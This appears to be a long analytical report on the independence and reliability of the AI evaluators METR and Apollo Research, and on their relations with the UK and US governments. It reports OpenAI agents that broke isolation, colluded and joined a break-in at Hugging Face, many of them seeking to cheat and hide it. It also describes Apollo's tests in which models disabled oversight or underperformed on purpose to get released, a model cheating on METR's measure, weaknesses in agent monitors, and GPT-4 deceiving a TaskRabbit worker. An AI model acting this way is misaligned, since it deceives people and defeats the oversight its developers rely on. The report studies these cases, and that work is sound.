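In July 2025 METR published a result that an alarmist lobby would have had reason to suppress. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers brought 246 tasks from those projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

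The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The researchers then examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards and the programmers' experience with AI tools.

The slowdown METR found counts against both charges. It didn't help anyone who wanted the public to think that AI was about to take over AI research, and it embarrassed the companies that sell these tools, including Anthropic. METR had committed itself to the trial before it knew the result, as a critic could point out, but it could still have played down the slowdown, as a lobby might. Instead, it reported the slowdown in the abstract.

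Sixteen people is a small sample, though, and all of them were experts working on code they already knew. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
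| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR called the new data unreliable and thought AI probably saved more time than the data showed. By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

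METR measured a small effect and then argued that the real one was bigger. This could make a reader suspicious, but the missing tasks would bias the result in the direction METR described, and METR published the raw estimates, the data and the problem with its pay rate. It also called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown.

### The task-length measure

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, has probably alarmed more people than anything else METR has published. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest figures had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". If METR exaggerates AI progress, an exaggerated time horizon would do the most damage.

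METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold each year. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind that estimate took human contractors eight hours or less, so they were becoming too short for the best models. For a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis, put the newer trend at about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon by early 2026, at about 12 hours, compared with 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

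The common objection that a tool that fails half the time is useless matters for what a model can do today, but hardly at all for the trend. On the curve that METR fits, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, a 12-hour horizon shrinks to three hours. But as long as β stays about the same across models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and grows just as fast. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* shows that this roughly holds in practice, since the 80% chart has shorter horizons but is still exponential.

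METR's figures for how long tasks take people are a weaker point. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task, treats the average as exact, and ignores those who failed. Where nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate. In November 2026, a pseudonymous analyst reworked the numbers to see how much this matters (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 or 28 hours.

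Counting people's failed attempts would make AI look more capable, because when many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when ErnestScribbler counted the failures. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. That would probably understate AI progress too, because stronger people finish sooner and make hard tasks look short. An evaluator biased toward alarm would more likely make errors that overstate AI's capabilities.

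The measure's bigger limitation is that it covers only a particular set of software tasks. METR's own trial is a good reason not to use the measure to judge how useful AI is at work.

By the second half of 2026 the measure was also failing at the top of its range, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had shown. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR declined to endorse the 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which a lobby that wanted to frighten people could have publicised.

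### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are a better test of whether METR is captured. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

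On 20 October, a month before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

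The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues said that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made small changes after its feedback but changed no conclusions.

METR's other reviews have followed a similar pattern. The first (METR, 2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, but objected that the tests could miss "instinctual" misaligned reasoning in the model. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate (METR, 2026). In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but added that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own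 early warning threshold.

A sceptic can fairly point out that METR agreed all four times that the risk was low. That agreement is very weak evidence either way, because an honest reviewer would agree if the risk really was low, and a captured one would agree whatever the risk. METR's objections are better evidence that it was honest, since a captured reviewer had no need to raise them.

METR also examined AI developers' systems directly and published faults it found. Its *Updates* page lists new weaknesses that its staff found in March 2026 in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and that October in OpenAI's.

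A better test of METR's independence is probably still to come. In October it accepted Anthropic's conclusion mostly because the models were too weak to do great harm. When the models are stronger, METR will have to find a better reason to agree or tell Anthropic that it is wrong.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence for capture comes from METR's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no fee, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

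The evaluators were frank about the agents but said much less about the company. The report established that OpenAI's separation of the agents had failed, but its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another attack, earlier incidents during training, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause, as The Decoder reported. It had also accepted that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one, which is what it got, could establish basic facts sooner.

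OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. According to Wijk and colleagues, the report disclosed all the redactions that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response Wijk and colleagues edited its emphasis and tone, among other things. They thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage the companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

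METR's footnote clearly confirms the milder version of the capture charge, that the wish to be invited back affects how METR writes about a company. It doesn't show that METR hid anything, and a captured auditor would probably have left the footnote out. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, and the second time it gave them fuller records after they had complained of gaps.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has described the same pressure, writing online that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal ways of making life harder for critics, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners, but did not list donors as a cause.

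### Apollo's scheming tests and the chimpanzee comparison

The charge of alarmism is stronger against Apollo's best-known work, its 2024 tests for scheming. Apollo gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. The model then came across information suggesting that its developers wanted something else, and had a chance to act unethically, such as by disabling an oversight mechanism. Another test included information that the developers would not release the model if it got more than half of a set of questions right. The model did worse than it had without that information, and its chain of thought included a statement that it needed to underperform. Apollo concluded that five models could scheme, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

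In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it.

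Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research repeated the old mistakes. It relied on anecdotes, often had no proper control condition, lacked a theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as though they had human intentions. One of their examples came from ARC Evals, now called METR. GPT-4 had deceived a TaskRabbit worker by pretending to be blind, but the researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing.

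The critics' best argument is that the scenarios researchers give models can make ordinary inconsistency look alarming. Nobody would worry if a model told to recommend one dessert sometimes recommended another after reading that it was better. When the conflict is between a goal and an order to shut down, the same inconsistency is taken as evidence that AI resists human control. Such a test also can't show how often a model would behave that way in a less contrived situation.

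They also wrote that a small set of overlapping authors, all from a "tight-knit community" that expected superhuman AI fairly soon, had produced most of the papers, and they saw a constant risk of bias and "groupthink". This is a stronger version of the alarmist charge than David Sacks's, since it comes from scientists who test AI for a government and take the danger seriously. It also doesn't depend on any claim about donors, because the scientists thought most safety researchers were sincerely worried, and that sincere worry was enough to make people read too much into a transcript.

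Apollo claims in its paper that models have scheming "capabilities", and a staged situation is a reasonable way to find out whether a model *can* do something. Its question test also compared the model's scores with and without the incentive, which is the kind of control the critics wanted. Apollo's claim that models "readily engage" in scheming is weaker, because it is about inclination. Summerfield and colleagues conceded that their criticisms did not fit every paper and that the field was good at releasing its code and data. They thought the evidence was too weak for strong claims "either way", so their critique does not support calling scheming a myth.

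Later events have strengthened Apollo's case. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to cheat and to conceal it, although nobody had written a story to tempt them. The agents were still being tested, and some of them had impossible tasks, so we can't tell from this how often deception happens in ordinary use. But the finding makes the danger that Apollo described look much less like a product of Apollo's own scripts. It doesn't improve Apollo's 2024 evidence, and Apollo now has a commercial reason to find deception, because it sells software for monitoring agents.

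### Where published results cannot help

The record weakens the claim that METR exaggerates. METR published a trial suggesting that AI was of no use to experts, kept a method that understated its best-known figures, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The record also weakens the cruder charge that METR has been captured by the companies it evaluates, since it told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Apollo's record is more mixed, at least on how firmly it stated its early results.

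None of this addresses the criticism that donors shape the work by choosing which questions to fund, because checking the findings for errors would not reveal a biased choice of questions.

Redactions also make it harder to check for bias. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of its research, saying that it wanted to keep the information from helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but not what conclusion it supports.

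The terms also vary between projects. Anthropic had a veto over the October review, while the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could ask for redactions but not block publication. Someone comparing METR's treatment of different companies would have to account for those terms before concluding that it had been kinder to one.

Unpublished work is the hardest to assess for bias. Outsiders don't know how many tests the evaluators began and dropped, or what they told companies in private. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they start. Summerfield and colleagues noted that a few researchers who study scheming in AI had begun to register parts of their analysis in advance. If evaluators listed each evaluation in a public register before testing began, outsiders could see which results were never published.

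## What happened in Britain

The British government began working with outside evaluators in 2023, and journalists were attacking the arrangement within weeks. The criticism has had plenty of time to take effect. Britain has had three prime ministers since then, the latest of whom, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

### The taskforce and its eleven partners

When Ian Hogarth became chair of what was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, the technology department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. In the UK government's first progress report, on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, or the companies risked "marking their own homework". By the second report, on 30 October, the taskforce had named eleven partners.

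| Partner | Work for the taskforce |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Assess risks just beyond the frontier before the November summit |
| Redwood Research; RAND | Help with the same work |
| Trail of Bits | Study risks where AI and cybersecurity overlap |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of AI's social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | Connect the taskforce with other scientists |
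| Advai; Faculty; Gryphon Scientific | Study how far AI can improve people's abilities in specialised fields |
| Apollo Research | Study the risk of losing human control over AI |
| OpenMined | Build technical infrastructure for safety research |

Public records give a price for at least three of these arrangements. The procurement notice *AI Safety Research Services* (Find a Tender, 2023) records a £487,325 contract with Faculty, a London AI company. The department held no competition, on the grounds that only Faculty could do the work. Trail of Bits received £406,100 for cyber evaluations, according to Find a Tender, and Contracts Finder (2024) lists a direct award of about £392,000 to Gryphon Scientific for 12 weeks' work in early 2024. The three contracts total nearly £1.3 million, a small part of the taskforce's initial £100 million.

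The progress reports give no price for the work of ARC Evals or Apollo. A "partnership" could mean a paid contract or a few weeks of free advice, so the word alone is weak evidence of how far the government relied on either group. But the subjects they worked on did reach ministers. In its second report, the UK government promised four ten-minute demonstrations on the first day of the summit, including one on loss of human control, which Apollo had been working on.

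Hogarth's partners were independent in that no company owned them, but they were less obviously neutral about which risks mattered. Open Philanthropy funded at least five of the eleven at some point: ARC, Apollo, RAND, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth also hired researchers from Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, as well as from DeepMind and Microsoft. Because the government had only one expert of its own, it was bound to take on outsiders' priorities when it relied on their skills.

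### Politico Europe and The Citizens

Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" appeared in Politico Europe in the same month as the first progress report. It linked the prime minister's new interest in safety to effective altruism. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later cited Clarke in arguing that worries about existential risk had often drawn attention away from the harm companies were already causing.

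The Citizens, a British campaign group, published a more detailed attack shortly before the summit, in a report known as "Cronyism". "Cronyism" looked at four of the taskforce's advisers and researchers and objected to their links with big technology companies as well as with effective altruists.

Two of the four had documented ties to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, the co-founder of ARC, was working at OpenAI and serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. He was also living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 was advising ARC. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who was helping the taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to the movement, though most of that presumably paid for research rather than going to him personally.

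The other two, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio, had ties to industry. Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparations for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Bengio's research institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google since 2016. ServiceNow, a supplier to the British government, had bought a company that Bengio co-founded.

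The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to give the taskforce "early or priority access to models". The Citizens used the same phrase but got an important fact backwards, writing that the companies would get the access. It also made Christiano, Clifford and Bengio sound more dominant than they were. They sat on a seven-member advisory board with a senior doctor, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and two other national security officials.

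Christiano's case is still a good example of a possible conflict of interest. He advised the taskforce while it was working with ARC Evals, then part of the organisation he had co-founded. He may have had no say in choosing the partners, but the government should have told the public about the connection either way.

Its published answers to such questions were general and predated The Citizens' report. The June announcement said that Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The first progress report added that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. That September, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed the partnerships among the signs of the taskforce's "rapid progress". None of these statements dealt with Christiano or Krueger, and The Citizens printed no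 replies from the men it named.

The critics also said that present harms hardly figured in the government's plans. They were right about the emphasis, since most of the partners worked on catastrophic or security risks, but they exaggerated. The Collective Intelligence Project sent both its founders to work on social evaluations, the taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, and another of the four demonstrations was about societal harm.

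AI companies were frightening Sunak too, which is a bigger problem for the story about effective altruists. *The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) special report for the New Statesman, describes how Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser, heard that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's own voice, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis briefed him on whether AI posed an existential threat. Anthropic's roots in effective altruism could explain its warnings, but not those from OpenAI or DeepMind. Not all the companies wanted the subject raised. A former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the focus on safety was putting people off AI.

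By December 2023 the libertarian magazine Spiked was also making the charge. Its article *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blamed money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried for making fringe beliefs respectable, and said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". So Britain, like Washington, had critics on both the left and the right.

### From safety to security

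Labour won the general election of July 2024, and its ministers soon came to see AI mainly as a solution to their budget problems. Dunn traces this to a cabinet meeting that November, where Hassabis told ministers that AI could bring economic growth and a faster, more productive state. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" in the room. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, later spoke of a £45 billion jackpot for the public sector. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and a month later the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

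The government gave security as its reason for the change, which techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, summarised as a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security. Ministers also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute (AISI) now lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as its main concerns. The list does not include societal harm, which was one of the four subjects at the 2023 summit. Some work on societal harm has continued under other names, including research with Google DeepMind on AI's economic effects and with Microsoft on societal resilience.

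The institute kept almost everything that effective altruists cared about. Its research agenda of May 2025 included AI alignment and control (how to contain AI systems that don't do what people intend). In July it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million, according to Security World Market's *AI Security Institute joins forces to safeguard AI development*. A contract notice from the same month still used the 2023 wording of the institute's mission, which was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity".

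The early criticism is therefore a poor explanation for the renaming. The Citizens and AI Now wanted less attention to a distant catastrophe and more to bias, disinformation and monopoly. Ministers acting on their criticism would hardly have dropped bias and kept loss of control. Dropping bias would have suited Spiked better, but it surely would not have approved of the Alignment Project.

The new emphasis was also close to what one of the evaluators, Apollo Research, had asked for. In October 2023 Apollo recommended that the taskforce focus on national security and systemic risk, according to a summary in Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*. There is no reason to think that this advice caused the renaming sixteen months later. But the change is hard to read as an attempt to reduce Apollo's influence, because it went in the direction Apollo wanted.

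The government did not cite effective altruism as a reason. Ministers may have had reasons they didn't announce, and evidence of them may yet turn up in a debate or an email. But the new government's interest in growth is enough to explain why it preferred "security" to "safety", and the election explains the timing.

### The evaluators after February 2025

METR's relationship with the institute continued after the institute changed its name, since METR lists it under the new name as a partner and funder. The listing is good evidence that the relationship exists, but it doesn't describe their joint work, so it doesn't show how much the government depends on METR. British public money now supports a group that critics describe as controlled by private donors.

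Apollo has had frequent contact with British officials, and reports meetings with the institute, members of Parliament and members of the House of Lords. At the institute's conference on frontier AI safety frameworks, it presented a paper proposing that companies report "precursory capabilities" to government bodies such as the institute. These are smaller abilities that a model would need before it acquired a dangerous one. Any organization with a policy team seeks meetings, so Apollo's meetings are weaker evidence of its standing with government than an official request or an official job would be.

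Apollo's part in the International AI Safety Report is more impressive. An Apollo employee led the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of the 2023 summit, and AISI staff ran the project when the interim version came out in 2024. The British government kept funding the work, with a direct award of £720,000 to Mila in 2025. According to the notice on Find a Tender, officials had prepared a conflicts assessment. So two of the organisations that critics had linked to doomers or to Google were still doing official work on the most contested subject years later.

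The institute's largest known payment for outside evaluations went to Rethink Priorities, a research charity that grew out of the effective altruism movement and gave Apollo its legal home in 2023. In December 2024 the charity won a £545,000 contract to build "capture the flag" tests (Contracts Finder, 2025). These are hacking puzzles, each designed to isolate one ability that a model would need to carry out a cyberattack.

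A contract worth about nine times as much as the earlier one followed on 1 July 2025, less than five months after the renaming. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) records that Rethink Priorities UK beat 17 other bidders for work worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. The contract covers the same sort of tests that METR runs. Because Rethink Priorities lends its legal status to other groups, the notice doesn't show who did the work. But an official who wanted to keep effective altruists away from the institute would have objected to the bidder's name alone.

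The institute hasn't simply deferred to the evaluators. In the same month, while it was working with Apollo and METR, its own researchers published a criticism of studies of scheming, including work by both groups. The criticism concerned control conditions and evidence.

The government clearly needs the evaluators less than it did. In 2023 ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the government had not done. AISI now deals with the companies directly. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere commit those companies to working with it. In 2026 AISI added a partnership with Microsoft and tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

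AISI produces its own version of METR's best-known measure, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete alone. In 2026 it reported that this length had been doubling every few months for frontier models on cyber tasks, and that the doubling had sped up. METR had made task length a familiar way to describe AI progress, so its ideas may well have shaped AISI's work, but ministers can now get such figures from civil servants.

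### Criticism turns to the companies

Most of the British argument about who influences AI policy is no longer about effective altruists. In *Code Dependency*, published in the Labour-leaning journal Renewal, Shearer and Davies (2025) warned that the government's plans risked strengthening technology monopolies. They wanted independent research and forms of ownership that served the public. They were worried about Labour's enthusiasm for AI, whereas Politico Europe's earlier concern was Sunak's fear of it.

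Dunn goes further in his New Statesman article of April 2026, arguing that ministers are handing power to companies they neither control nor understand. Officials told him that text written by a language model had already got into an act of Parliament. He counted more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy and found 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. He also listed people who had moved between government and the industry, including Sunak, who now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne, who has joined OpenAI. Dunn treats the AI Security Institute quite kindly, describing it as "still regarded as a global leader".

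The government says in its defence that it needs the companies. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister described the 2025 agreements as a framework for voluntary collaboration and said the government was also backing British firms through a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* reported that more than a third of the "Sovereign AI" money had gone to companies that were ultimately American-owned.

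By 2026 Clifford had advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, and he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He then accepted a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that this created a "clear conflict of interest". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment officials had made before they agreed to it, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal. The Citizens had raised Clifford's ties to AI companies three years earlier, and that part of its report has held up much better than the part about effective altruism.

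Onwurah doesn't mention effective altruism. Most of her other questions are about the Hugging Face break-in, including whether the companies test their models well enough before release and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. Stricter requirements in either area would give evaluators more work. Her question about recusal could cause trouble for METR, though, because a committee that objects to Clifford's two jobs might also ask about an evaluator who discusses a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.

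### How the four signs moved

The contracts suggest that evaluators linked to effective altruism did not lose standing with government. The largest known award to a group with roots in effective altruism was made through a competition, almost two years after Politico Europe's article. The article also cannot explain why Faculty had a paid contract in 2023 when the reports gave no price for ARC Evals' work, because the department signed with Faculty on 5 September, before the article came out.

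Consultation also seems to have continued, at least for Apollo. Appointments are harder to judge. Christiano's seat on the advisory board gave someone from the evaluation field a formal role inside the British government, while Apollo's chapter is part of an international report that Britain supports. The chapter may carry less formal status, but one that governments read could matter more than a board seat.

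Officials probably use the evaluators' findings less than they did, because the institute can now test models itself and publish the results under the government's name. Hogarth set out his plan to build that capacity in his first progress report, before most of the criticism appeared. By his second report, seven weeks later, his researchers' combined experience at the frontier of AI had tripled to 150 years. Critics of effective altruism might welcome the result, but their criticism probably didn't prompt it, since Hogarth had been hiring for this work since June.

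No known record shows officials ending a partnership because of an evaluator's donors, or a minister giving those donors as a reason to keep an evaluator out. One or the other would be needed to show that the criticism did damage. The record does include a £5 million contract, a grant to METR and a chapter by Apollo, all of which a government worried about effective altruism could easily have avoided.

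## Washington from 2023 to the refocusing of 2025

Some of the early critics in Washington sat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, the agency in charge of AI testing. NIST announced the US AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, and within six weeks the committee had complained to the agency.

### The House letter and the RAND grant

Six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories as three Republicans (committee chair Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee).

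Part of their complaint was about how NIST chose its partners. In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokeswoman said NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund AI safety research by two outside groups, apparently with no competition or public notice. NIST failed to mention the grants at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

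The members also doubted the research itself. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential", that outside groups tended to "hide behind secrecy", and that people in the field could not agree on basic definitions. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. They didn't mention METR or Apollo, but the complaint about secrecy applied fairly well to METR's early work, since a non-disclosure agreement covered its test of GPT-4. In 2025, scientists at the UK institute made a similar complaint about scheming research.

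The members had complained about procedure and quality. They did not name the two groups, and the published extracts don't mention effective altruism. Politico identified RAND as one of the groups, citing two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. Both said that members and staff of the committee were worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. The two sources may well have been right, and the footnote is consistent with their account, but Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and Lofgren's declined to comment. By February, the complaint had become one about effective altruists, and VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* incorrectly reported that the lawmakers themselves had said they were particularly concerned about RAND.

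A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. With this reply, NIST backed away from what committee staff said they had heard in November.

It is unclear what became of the grant. There is no known announcement of an award to RAND under this plan, which suggests but doesn't prove that NIST dropped the plan. NIST (2024) announced a $6 million award for AI evaluation that September, but it went to Carnegie Mellon University through a different grant programme, and nothing connects it to the earlier plan. If RAND did lose the grant, it would be the clearest material loss in Washington in this period for an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, though the lack of a competition alone would have been reason enough for NIST to back down.

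The signatories still wanted the institute to go ahead. Ten weeks after the letter, Stevens and Obernolte, joined by Lofgren, asked the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). The institute badly needed the money, and Rumman Chowdhury, the expert on social harms who had worked with the British taskforce, told VentureBeat that it was an "unfunded mandate". She had welcomed the House letter, but she was pleased that the institute was part of NIST, whose staff she called "sort of the adults in the room".

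### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 the criticism shifted from funding to the expected appointment of one researcher, Paul Christiano. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign because they expected the institute to hire him. Christiano had co-founded the organisation in which METR began, and The Citizens had already criticised his role as an adviser to the British taskforce. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had secretly rushed him through the hiring process, and the choice reportedly came directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

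The evidence for a revolt is thin for so strong a word, since it consists of "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave, or how seriously. It published before Raimondo, Christiano or the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had replied to its questions. No resignation over the appointment has come to light since. These gaps do not necessarily mean the sources invented the story, because civil servants have good reasons not to attack their own secretary's choice by name.

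Only Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, spoke on the record, and he did not confirm the threats. He said he could understand why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive, since they were used to careful, well-grounded measurement and the institute would have to test for hypothetical risks. This is a better objection than the one about Christiano's beliefs, because it would apply to anyone who took the job. Kaushik also called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Biden's order had told NIST to address. He attributed the haste to the order's very tight deadlines.

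Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety anyway on 16 April, and announced four other senior appointments, including Adam Russell as chief vision officer and Rob Reich as senior adviser. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, which Phib (2024) reposted on the effective altruism forum, credited Christiano with launching "a leading initiative to conduct third-party evaluations of frontier models", by then part of METR. The department treated his connection to METR as a qualification, weeks after his critics had publicised his links to effective altruism.

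Some press coverage of Christiano's appointment was scathing. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which quotes an Ars Technica article, overstated his role, since Kelly ran the institute. It also included the official defence that the new leaders were "the best in their fields". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented Christiano's job, RAND's part in Biden's order and Open Philanthropy's grants as evidence of a pattern of influence. The pattern is partly real, as the same donors supported several of these people. But their critics had failed to stop Christiano's appointment, the most important American appointment of someone from the evaluation field.

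### What the evaluators gained in 2024

METR and Apollo joined the institute's consortium at its launch. NIST (2024) published the list of founding members in February, less than two months after the House letter. The list also included RAND, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, a contract that lets outside organisations work with a federal laboratory.

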